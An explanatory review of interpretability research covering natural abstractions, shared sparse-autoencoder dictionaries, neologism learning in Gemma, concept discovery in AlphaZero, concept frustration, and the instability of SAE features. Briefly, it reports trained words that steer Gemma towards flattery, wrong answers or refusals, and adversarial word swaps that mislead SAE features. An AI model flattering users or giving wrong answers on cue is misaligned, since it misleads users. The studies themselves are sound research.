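The world itself might produce a match with human concepts even if the format doesn't. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the world lends itself to certain summaries and that many different learners will discover them.

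The air in a balloon, for example, consists of an enormous number of molecules. Someone on the other side of the room could hardly improve their predictions by knowing where each molecule is, because almost everything that matters at that distance depends on a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume. In symbols, a good summary satisfies

P(distant events | every detail) ≈ P(distant events | summary)

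The hypothesis is that most things have summaries far smaller than their full description, that a wide range of learners will settle on roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life. If all of this is true, a capable network should have a concept of trees for the same reason people do, whether it stores that concept in a named slot or as a direction.

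Some researchers hope that this extends to more abstract ideas. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* considers whether *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might be a natural concept. If so, researchers might find it in an AI's model of the world and direct the AI towards it. But a concept that helps to predict balloons or trees is much more likely to be natural than one that describes how an AI ought to behave.

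### Features that networks share

One way to test whether learners converge is to look for the same features in networks that different people trained separately. Ordinary SAEs make this difficult because each network gets its own dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for several image networks. At each training step, the method picks one network at random and turns its activation into a list of feature levels. It then uses that list to rebuild all the networks' activations for the same image.

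The shared features ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. This is evidence that the networks have something in common, since features from one would otherwise be useless for rebuilding another's activations. But a dictionary that has to work for every network will be biased towards what they share, so we can't infer from its shared features how much of each network is shared.

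Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, force the networks to agree more closely. They use DINO, which learned from pictures alone, and the two halves of CLIP, one for pictures and one for captions. Each network gives every item in the dictionary a score, and the method adds up the scores and activates the items with the highest totals. In this invented example it activates only one:

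| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| CLIP, pictures | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| CLIP, captions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The shared rule makes all three networks use item 3, although each would have activated a different item without it. Training also requires each network's feature levels to help rebuild the activations of the others, which encourages the item to carry similar information in each.

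Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measure agreement with *Jaccard similarity*, also called intersection over union. Two sets of nine things with eight in common score 0.80. The concepts that SPARC's items stand for in different networks had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal SAE.

Much of this gap comes from the design. When active items were selected separately for each network, 48.8% of the 8,192 items never became active for one of the three. Under the shared rule, no item could be active for some networks and inactive for others, and 84.4% were active for all three. The comparison also puts universal SAEs at a disadvantage because Thasarathan and colleagues developed them for image networks, and one of the networks here processes captions. The score of 0.80 is better evidence that researchers can build a common dictionary than that the networks had already learned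 common concepts.

Even complete agreement among networks wouldn't show that they agree with people. Networks often learn from similar photographs, taken and selected in similar ways, so they can pick up the same accidental patterns. If three networks all recognise horses partly by the grass around them, they can agree with one another and still miss a horse in a car park. Captions can also produce agreement that doesn't depend on natural abstractions, because they teach networks human distinctions directly, as may have happened with CLIP's country features.

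## The case that some machine concepts have no human counterpart

Networks that learn from captions or other human writing pick up many of their distinctions from people, but they may also draw distinctions that people don't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect some concepts to belong only to people and others only to machines. They think even concepts that seem to be shared would differ on close inspection.

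Hewitt and his co-authors give the example of a unit that OpenAI found in one of its networks in 2017. Its activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, so it became known as the "sentiment neuron". They would give it a new name, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), to remind people that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out yet.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that gaps between machine and human concepts will close as networks improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that these gaps narrowed only while machines were catching up with people, and will widen once machines outperform them. The gaps wouldn't necessarily widen, though, because a machine could outperform people by applying human concepts faster or to more cases.

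Another objection is that people can describe any machine concept with enough existing words. Hewitt and his co-authors largely accept this but think that long descriptions are too clumsy to build on. Without the word "house", for example, nobody could form "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't show whether they would stand for anything people couldn't already think.

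### Making a new word

A language model takes in each token as an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues create a new word, or *neologism*, by adding one embedding:

1. Add a token that occurs in no existing text, and start its embedding at random or as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Put the token into ordinary prompts, such as a request for a recipe followed by "Give me a ___ answer".
3. For each prompt, supply one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
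4. Adjust the new embedding to make the first response more probable relative to the second, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

Suppose the model initially gives the wanted response a probability of 0.01 and the unwanted one 0.04. If training changes these to 0.06 and 0.02, the wanted response goes from a quarter as likely as the unwanted one to three times as likely. Because training leaves the rest of the model fixed, the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

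Hewitt and his co-authors tried this on Gemma, an open language model from Google. One new word stood for keeping to a requested length. The unmodified model never met the limits they set, such as 600 to 1,000 words, but with the new word it met them much more often. Another word stood for variety. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, and 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

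Both of these words taught the model a human concept, while the word in the remaining trial was meant to express one of the model's own concepts, "good" as Gemma judges it. Gemma scored its own responses to a set of questions, and the experimenters trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote effusive prose. When asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused. Gemma gave the two kinds of response average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

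The refusal is interesting because the experimenters hadn't trained the word's negation, and refusals were often the responses Gemma scored lowest. But the difference in scores is small. Anyone reading the scores could also have seen that Gemma often scored refusals low, without a new word.

### Asking a model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with seven simple concepts and a newer version of Gemma. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each new word closed. For the concept "one-sentence answer", Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, so answers averaged about two sentences.

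They also asked Gemma what each word meant, although its training had included no definitions. To check the replies, they put Gemma's synonyms or a longer description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect again:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
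| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which fits the view that existing vocabulary is enough. But Gemini, a stronger Google model, wrote them from Gemma's replies to twelve questions, and it may have drawn on how Gemma behaved in those replies as well as on their content. The concepts also came from people, so it isn't surprising that English could describe them.

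In an earlier informal test, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. When the experimenters asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4, even though nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning. Not every odd request has this effect, since asking for "a record answer" didn't shorten Gemma's replies.

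Other synonyms probably reflect where an embedding started more than what it learned. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap.

A further experiment came closer to a machine concept. The new word "likely" stood for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference response. A person can't judge this by reading the responses. Asking for a "likely" answer succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the experimenters put five examples in the prompt instead. But asking for a "short" answer, using another word trained alongside "likely", produced responses that met the "likely" standard 72% of the time. The word "likely" may therefore mostly have made answers shorter. The experimenters point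 out that when they asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers, only 4% were short. But only 24% of the answers to that request met the "likely" standard.

### Whether the word names anything in the model

A word can steer a model's behaviour without matching any concept the model already has. The experimenters choose the responses the word should produce, and training can settle on any embedding that produces them. Suppose they trained a word on responses that flatter the user when the question is about cooking and give wrong answers when it is about history. If the word worked, that would not show that the model already had this concept.

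Hewitt and colleagues concede that new words don't solve the problem of *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model does. They count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it. If Gemma's "good" matched the human one except that it favoured long answers, a user could ask for answers that are "good" but short and check whether they were both.

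That is a reasonable test for people who want to control a model, but someone inspecting a model needs to know which concepts it uses when the new word isn't in the prompt. The rest of the model is fixed and Gemma can sometimes describe a word's effect, which is some indirect evidence that the words connect to concepts the model already had. But both sets of trials measured only the responses. A more direct test would trace what the new embedding changes in later layers and look for the same changes in ordinary prompts.

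### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have.

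AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The experimenters wanted concepts it had learned late in training, so they picked positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play the search chose with worse lines it had explored. They assumed that some concept explained the choice and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

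In a layer with three units, for example, the preferred line might produce the activations (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 1, 2), while a worse line produces (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 3 and 4 and the worse line scores of 1 and 2. Many directions would separate the two lines, and the method chooses one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Such a direction usually involves few units. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the comparison.

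A direction found in this way may apply only to the position it came from, or it may stand for something every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove such cases:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
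- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could always reproduce it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is only a rough guide to what people know, because it compares positions that arise in games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

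As further evidence of novelty, Schut and colleagues counted how many independent directions were used by positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games. In the layer where they searched for most concepts, AlphaZero's games used 8,269 and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This suggests that AlphaZero has some concepts humans lack, but an extra direction isn't necessarily an extra concept.

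### What four grandmasters learned

The experimenters then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

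Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, and the number of puzzles per concept gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players might also have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do in general. The experimenters could rule this out when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, by comparing the results with training on random positions, but the human study had no such comparison.

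One of the puzzles shows what the players were learning. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could drive it away with a pawn, then planned to retreat it to the square the grandmaster had wanted to use in the first place. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, draws the pawn forward and weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, this allows White to give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. The same player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

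Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew a bishop can provoke a weakening pawn move, but they think the planned queen sacrifice is new. More generally, they suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and more to space and active pieces, and that it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, AlphaZero may have much the same concepts as a grandmaster but use them differently. Schut and colleagues' definition of "super-human knowledge" allows for this, since it includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

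The teaching did not work for every concept. One concept involved gaining space despite having fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the teaching but missed its move in another afterwards.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe what they found as "machine-unique knowledge" in the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The study can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people are unable to learn, because the experimenters chose teachable ones. Another network's ability to learn a concept is also an imperfect guide to whether a person can.

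### A missing concept in a flat world

A concept can also be missing in a much weaker sense, when people know it but nobody put it in the model's concept set. For example, some of the unlabelled slots in Steerling-8B held familiar concepts such as British spellings. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect when a concept set lacks something that matters for the task.

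They illustrate it with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, as it normally does. But the Earth is round, so diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The traveller has no concept of depth, so can't make sense of this.

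In their simulated version, the Earth has a radius of 1 and distances run parallel to its surface. A point on the equator is 1.57 from each pole. Halfway to the centre, the radius is 0.5 and both distances shrink to 0.79. In a flat world, both distances would stay the same at any depth.

The test looks for a hidden concept whose relations to two known concepts don't fit the relation between those two. Call the known concepts A and B and the hidden one H. The three are *frustrated* if

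sign of similarity(A, B) ≠ sign of [similarity(A, H) × similarity(B, H)]

Suppose A and B have a similarity of about −0.6, and their similarities to H are −0.5 and −0.4. The product of their similarities to H is (−0.5) × (−0.4) = +0.20. Since A and B are both opposed to H, one would expect them to resemble each other, but their similarity is negative, so the signs clash. If B's similarity to H were +0.4 instead, the product would be −0.20 and the signs would match.

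A clash suggests that the two known concepts give a misleading picture without the third. It isn't a logical contradiction, because three quantities can all be negatively related, as they are on the round Earth. The term comes from physics, where three magnets can't each point opposite to the other two.

In practice, the known concepts are the directions in a concept bottleneck model. The candidates for H are features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool some researchers recommend for finding concepts nobody has named. The test scores each pair of known concepts by the largest absolute product among the clashing features. In the example, this would be 0.20 if no other feature clashed more strongly. The overall score is the average over all pairs, counting pairs without a clash as zero.

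### How well the test works

Parisini and colleagues argue that the usual way of comparing directions isn't suitable because it gives equal weight to parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the task. They therefore train an ordinary network on the task and weight each direction by how much a small step along it would change that network's prediction, focusing on cases where the network is unsure.

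Weighting units by their effect on the prediction can reverse a similarity. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an unweighted similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. If only the first unit affects the prediction, the two directions are equivalent for the task, and their weighted similarity is 1.

The experimenters ran 50 simulations of each world, in which the models had to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The task-weighted score averaged 0.198 in the round world and 0.126 in the flat one. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the worlds really had the same score, was 0.0054 (0.0059 in the supplementary table). The plain measure did not differ significantly between the two worlds (p = 0.118).

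The flat world should have had no frustration, so its score of 0.126 is a substantial false alarm. In the simulations, scores tend to be higher when a frustrating concept is missing, but one score on a new task would be difficult to interpret. The experimenters also tried five definitions of "unsure" on this comparison and chose the one that gave the strongest result, which makes the p-value somewhat too low. All five definitions gave results in the same direction.

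In another 600 simulated datasets, they controlled how the hidden concepts were related to the known ones. Bottleneck models were right 69.9% of the time when the relations clashed and 71.8% when they were consistent, while ordinary networks scored 93.6% in both cases. The clash therefore lowered the bottleneck models' accuracy slightly, but even without it they trailed ordinary networks by about 22 percentage points.

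They also tested real data by leaving out a concept and then putting it back. In one task, a model had to recognise sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns by their white upperparts and gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern:

| | Headlines, concept missing | Headlines, concept included | Birds, concept missing | Birds, concept included |
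|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-weighted frustration | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The fall in frustration had a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The plain measure again showed no difference. Accuracy improved on average, but the p-values were 0.058 and 0.097. Each comparison uses ten repetitions that share most of their training data, so even the frustration results are weaker than their p-values suggest.

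People already had names for both missing concepts, and the experimenters had chosen them because their correlations formed a frustrated triple. If the missing concept were unknown, the test would only point to an unnamed feature. People would still have to study it to find out whether it was something familiar they had left off the list, like the wing pattern, or something no one had thought of, like depth for the traveller.

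## Do the features found in trained networks match human concepts?

Parisini and colleagues took the candidates for their hidden concept from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This choice assumes that the dictionary's items stand for something meaningful. But an SAE is trained only to rebuild activations with as little feature activity as possible, and the features that do this best may not be the ones people would choose.

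### What sparsity rewards

Suppose that an image network has one direction for "dog", (1, 0), and another for "snow", (0, 1), and that a photograph of a dog in snow produces the activation (2, 1). An SAE can rebuild this activation exactly with 2 units of "dog" and 1 unit of "snow", or with a single "dog in snow" feature that points in the direction (2, 1). The level of the merged feature is the length of the activation, √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. If the sparsity penalty has a weight of 1, the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 for the separate features and about 2.24 for the merged one, so merging gives a lower loss. Merging also helps SAEs that limit the number of active features, because the merged feature takes up one place instead of two.

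Merging features can also increase the sparsity penalty in a small dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word for "no sidewalk". Similarly, an SAE with only "dog in snow" and "no snow", (0, −1), would need both features to represent a dog on grass. The penalty would be 2.24 + 1 = 3.24, compared with 2 for a plain "dog" feature. If a share *p* of the dog photographs contain snow, the average penalty is 3.24 − *p* with the merged feature and 2 + *p* with separate ones. Merging therefore gives a lower average penalty only if more than 62% of the dog photographs contain snow.

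A larger dictionary can contain separate features for "dog", "snow" and "dog in snow". The SAE can then use "dog in snow" for dogs in snow and "dog" for other dogs, so the "dog" feature no longer fires on every dog. Researchers call this *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They looked for features that show which letter a word begins with. A feature for words that start with "l", for example, might not activate on "lion" because a "lion" feature already encodes the first letter. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs. They also found *splitting*, where several features share one concept. Two features together identified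 words that start with "l" much better than the best single feature did, while for "n" a second feature made little difference.

Because of absorption, a "dog" feature can be inactive even when the network has detected a dog. The SAE's training causes this failure, whereas training a probe on labelled photographs would not reward it for leaving out dogs in snow.

### Whether the same features come back

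An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the *seed*. If SAEs found the network's true features, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. The seed affected which features were learned in three language models and several types of SAE. It mattered more for the *TopK* type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, than for SAEs with the penalty used in the dog example.

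*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a way to make SAEs more stable and measures agreement between them as Paulo and Belrose do. It pairs the features of two SAEs one to one by the similarity of their directions. Under its strictest criterion, a pair counts as shared only if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both produce that pair, and both similarities exceed 0.7.

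Two SAEs can fail this test even when their features span the same space. Suppose one has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a feature from one and a feature from the other is 0.67, so none count as shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in real SAEs. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed. Unstable features didn't reappear individually, but they fell within regions of activation space that did. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, while unstable ones often responded to rare details of spelling or wording. By pooling features from several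 seeds, they built more stable SAEs that explained just as much of the variation in the activations.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They propose that networks do have basic features, and that an SAE of limited size learns the most common ones first. If so, larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones and add to them. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn each text into one list of numbers. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. The overlap was at most 15%, and usually zero, with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

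These results are compatible with the instability that Paulo and Belrose reported. The persistent features of a 4,000-item dictionary would make up only about 2% of the largest one, so their persistence is little evidence about the rest. Researchers can therefore have more confidence in common features than in rare ones. But even a feature that appears in every SAE needn't match a human concept, since they might all merge the dog with the snow.

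### SAEs against random features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover the right features by creating artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a mixture of about 20 of those directions. They also gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

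When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) explained about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true feature directions; one of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the activations contained the information needed to recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four types explained about 71% of the variation in this case, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

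TopK was also the type that Paulo and Belrose found less stable in real language models. Success on artificial data may therefore not carry over to real activations, where features occur together in complicated ways.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. They used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, and restricted training in three ways:

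- **Random directions.** The directions that the SAE uses to rebuild an activation stay at their random starting values.
- **Near-random directions.** These directions can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- **Random triggers.** The weights that determine which texts activate a feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions for rebuilding.

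One of the tests was causal editing. The experimenters replaced some of the feature levels for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table shows the results for editing, along with the share of variation that the SAEs explained:

| Measure | Fully trained | Near-random directions | Random directions | Random triggers |
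|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The near-random SAEs also did well when language models wrote descriptions of their features and used them to predict whether a text would activate a feature. The predictions were correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for fully trained SAEs of the same type.

The near-random restriction still left features room to learn a great deal, however, so their success doesn't show that learning is unnecessary. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is high for a space with over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity close to zero. The SAEs with fully random parts are a better comparison, and they did clearly worse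 at reconstruction and editing.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random directions still did surprisingly well on some tests. When the experimenters chose the single feature that best indicated a concept such as positive sentiment, these SAEs were right 70% of the time at one setting, the same as fully trained ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Even when the features had random triggers, about 30% of them had descriptions that predicted their activity more than 70% of the time. The model's activations may already group similar texts together, so that even a random feature responds to something people can describe.

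Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests but do not reject SAEs. Their results mean that a plausible description of a feature is weak evidence that it matches a human concept until someone has compared the description with what random features can achieve.

### Agreement with human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features in image networks with human concepts. They used photographs in which people had labelled either attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, or objects in everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that was active on the set of photographs most similar to the set with that label.

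Since a concept may be split among several features, they also combined up to three features, counting the group as active if any member was. Suppose that ten photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is active on five of these and no others, while feature B is active on six of these and one other photograph. The F1 scores are 0.67 for A and 0.71 for B. If both features are active on two of the ten, the pair covers nine of the ten and one photograph without a striped belly, and scores 0.90. Groups chosen this way consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

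A feature could still match "striped belly" by responding to something else that striped birds have in common. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator edit photographs so that only one attribute changed. One edit gave a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast without changing its pose, and another removed an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the features had the right meaning, those for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. Their score adds the net shares of before-and-after pairs in which these two changes happen, so 50% and 30% would give 0.8 out of a possible 2.

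Trained SAEs did much better than untrained ones on both tests, and the untrained ones scored close to zero on the image pairs. This is stronger evidence for a match than a good description, because the background stays the same and so can't explain the result. Some existing interpretability measures failed the comparison. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and another gave the untrained SAE a higher score. But the untrained SAE was an easier baseline to beat than an SAE with near-random directions would have been.

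The SAEs also matched the labels much less well than linear probes on the same activations did. Probes have an advantage because they are trained on the labels, while the SAE method uses labels only to select features. Still, the probes show that the activations contained information about these attributes that small groups of SAE features didn't isolate.

Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the score on edited pairs fell at the largest sizes for three of the four types of SAE. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect larger ones to recover more basic features if the number of active features is right. These views may differ because Klotz and colleagues mostly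 kept the number of active features fixed as the dictionary grew. They also worked with images and at most 4,096 features.

Labellers' mistakes can distort any test of this kind, and a feature for a familiar concept doesn't count as a match if the concept wasn't on the list. Probes and concept bottleneck models have the same problems.

### A change of one word

Editing a photograph should change the features for one attribute, but replacing a word with a synonym should hardly change a text's features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model make 50 versions of each text by replacing one word with a synonym. They then compared the most active SAE features before and after the replacement in three language models from the Gemma and Llama families.

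On average, only 66–73% of these features stayed the same after the change, so if 100 features were active for the original text, around 30 would drop out of the top 100. But the five strongest features never switched off, and the five weakest never switched on. A reader who looked only at the strongest features would probably notice little difference, but comparing the full lists would reveal many changes unrelated to the text's meaning.

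Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a feature can respond to a particular word. The texts were also only 5–30 tokens long, so one word was a sizeable part of each. Li and colleagues also searched for word changes designed to mislead. These could alter many SAE features while probes on the model's own activations still detected the general topic or tone. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from the SAE, although a probe for one broad topic has fewer ways to fail than a list of many specific features.

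### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

The choice of features may also be unstable because some concepts, like the circle of weekdays in language models, have no single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report similar manifolds (roughly, smooth curves or surfaces) for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where position corresponds to hue and lightness. These shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly.

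An SAE can represent a circle with a few features that together span the circle's plane, or with a separate feature for each part of the circle, such as one for each day. Bhalla and colleagues call the first *capture* and the second *tiling*.

The sparsity penalty favours tiling for the same reason it favours "dog in snow". For example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a circle with radius 1 is (0.71, 0.71). Rebuilding it from features along the two axes gives a penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while using one feature that points straight at it gives a penalty of only 1. The penalty would be lower if every part of the circle had its own feature, but the dictionary doesn't have room for all of them.

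In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs divide some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and cover others with several redundant features, a mixture they call *dilution*. A person who looks at only one of these features may name it "Wednesday" and miss that it is part of a calendar. Researchers can see the shape only by looking at the right group of features together. Bhalla and colleagues could recover such groups by checking which features tended to be active together, but they consider this unreliable when a feature responds to more than one thing.

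They suggest that curved concepts explain several known weaknesses of SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the same curve in different places. Raising one feature can push an activation off the curve, where the model behaves unpredictably. Descriptions of single features are poor because each feature covers only a fragment of the curve. This explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features fall within stable regions. But curves can't explain why most SAEs failed on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where every true feature was a straight direction.

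Linear probes and concept activation vectors also give each concept one direction, so neither can represent the whole of a curved concept, such as the circle of days.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, respond by building the dictionary from small groups of directions, or blocks, instead of single directions. Their *block-sparse featurizers* limit how many blocks are active, but an active block can use any combination of its directions. In one version, the penalty depends on the length of the block's contribution. The point (0.71, 0.71) then has a penalty of √(0.71² + 0.71²) ≈ 1, the same as every other point on the circle, so cutting the circle into pieces does not lower the penalty.

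Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. They measured how much of the variation in each shape's contribution the matching block explained (1 is a perfect score). The three versions of their method scored 0.93–0.97, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. They generated the mixtures to fit the assumptions of block sparsity, so the test shows the method works when those assumptions hold.

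On real image networks, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions, and the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. Some correspond to things people recognise, such as lighting and shadows. Earlier researchers had found separate units for curves at different angles in one network, and results from the new method suggest that these units all draw on one continuous surface. This makes it easier to see how the units are related, but people still have to work out what each position on the surface means.

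### Do the scores agree with people?

Most of these tests use labels or language models as substitutes for human judgement. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether different measures of interpretability agree, and checked one of them with people. They trained three types of SAE on the activations of three image networks, using three collections of photographs.

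Their own score adapts the description test for language models. It works as follows:

1. Divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Show a language model the captions from five photographs that strongly activate a feature, together with the activation in each square, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the language model captions from ten new photographs and have it use this explanation to predict the activation in each square.
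4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

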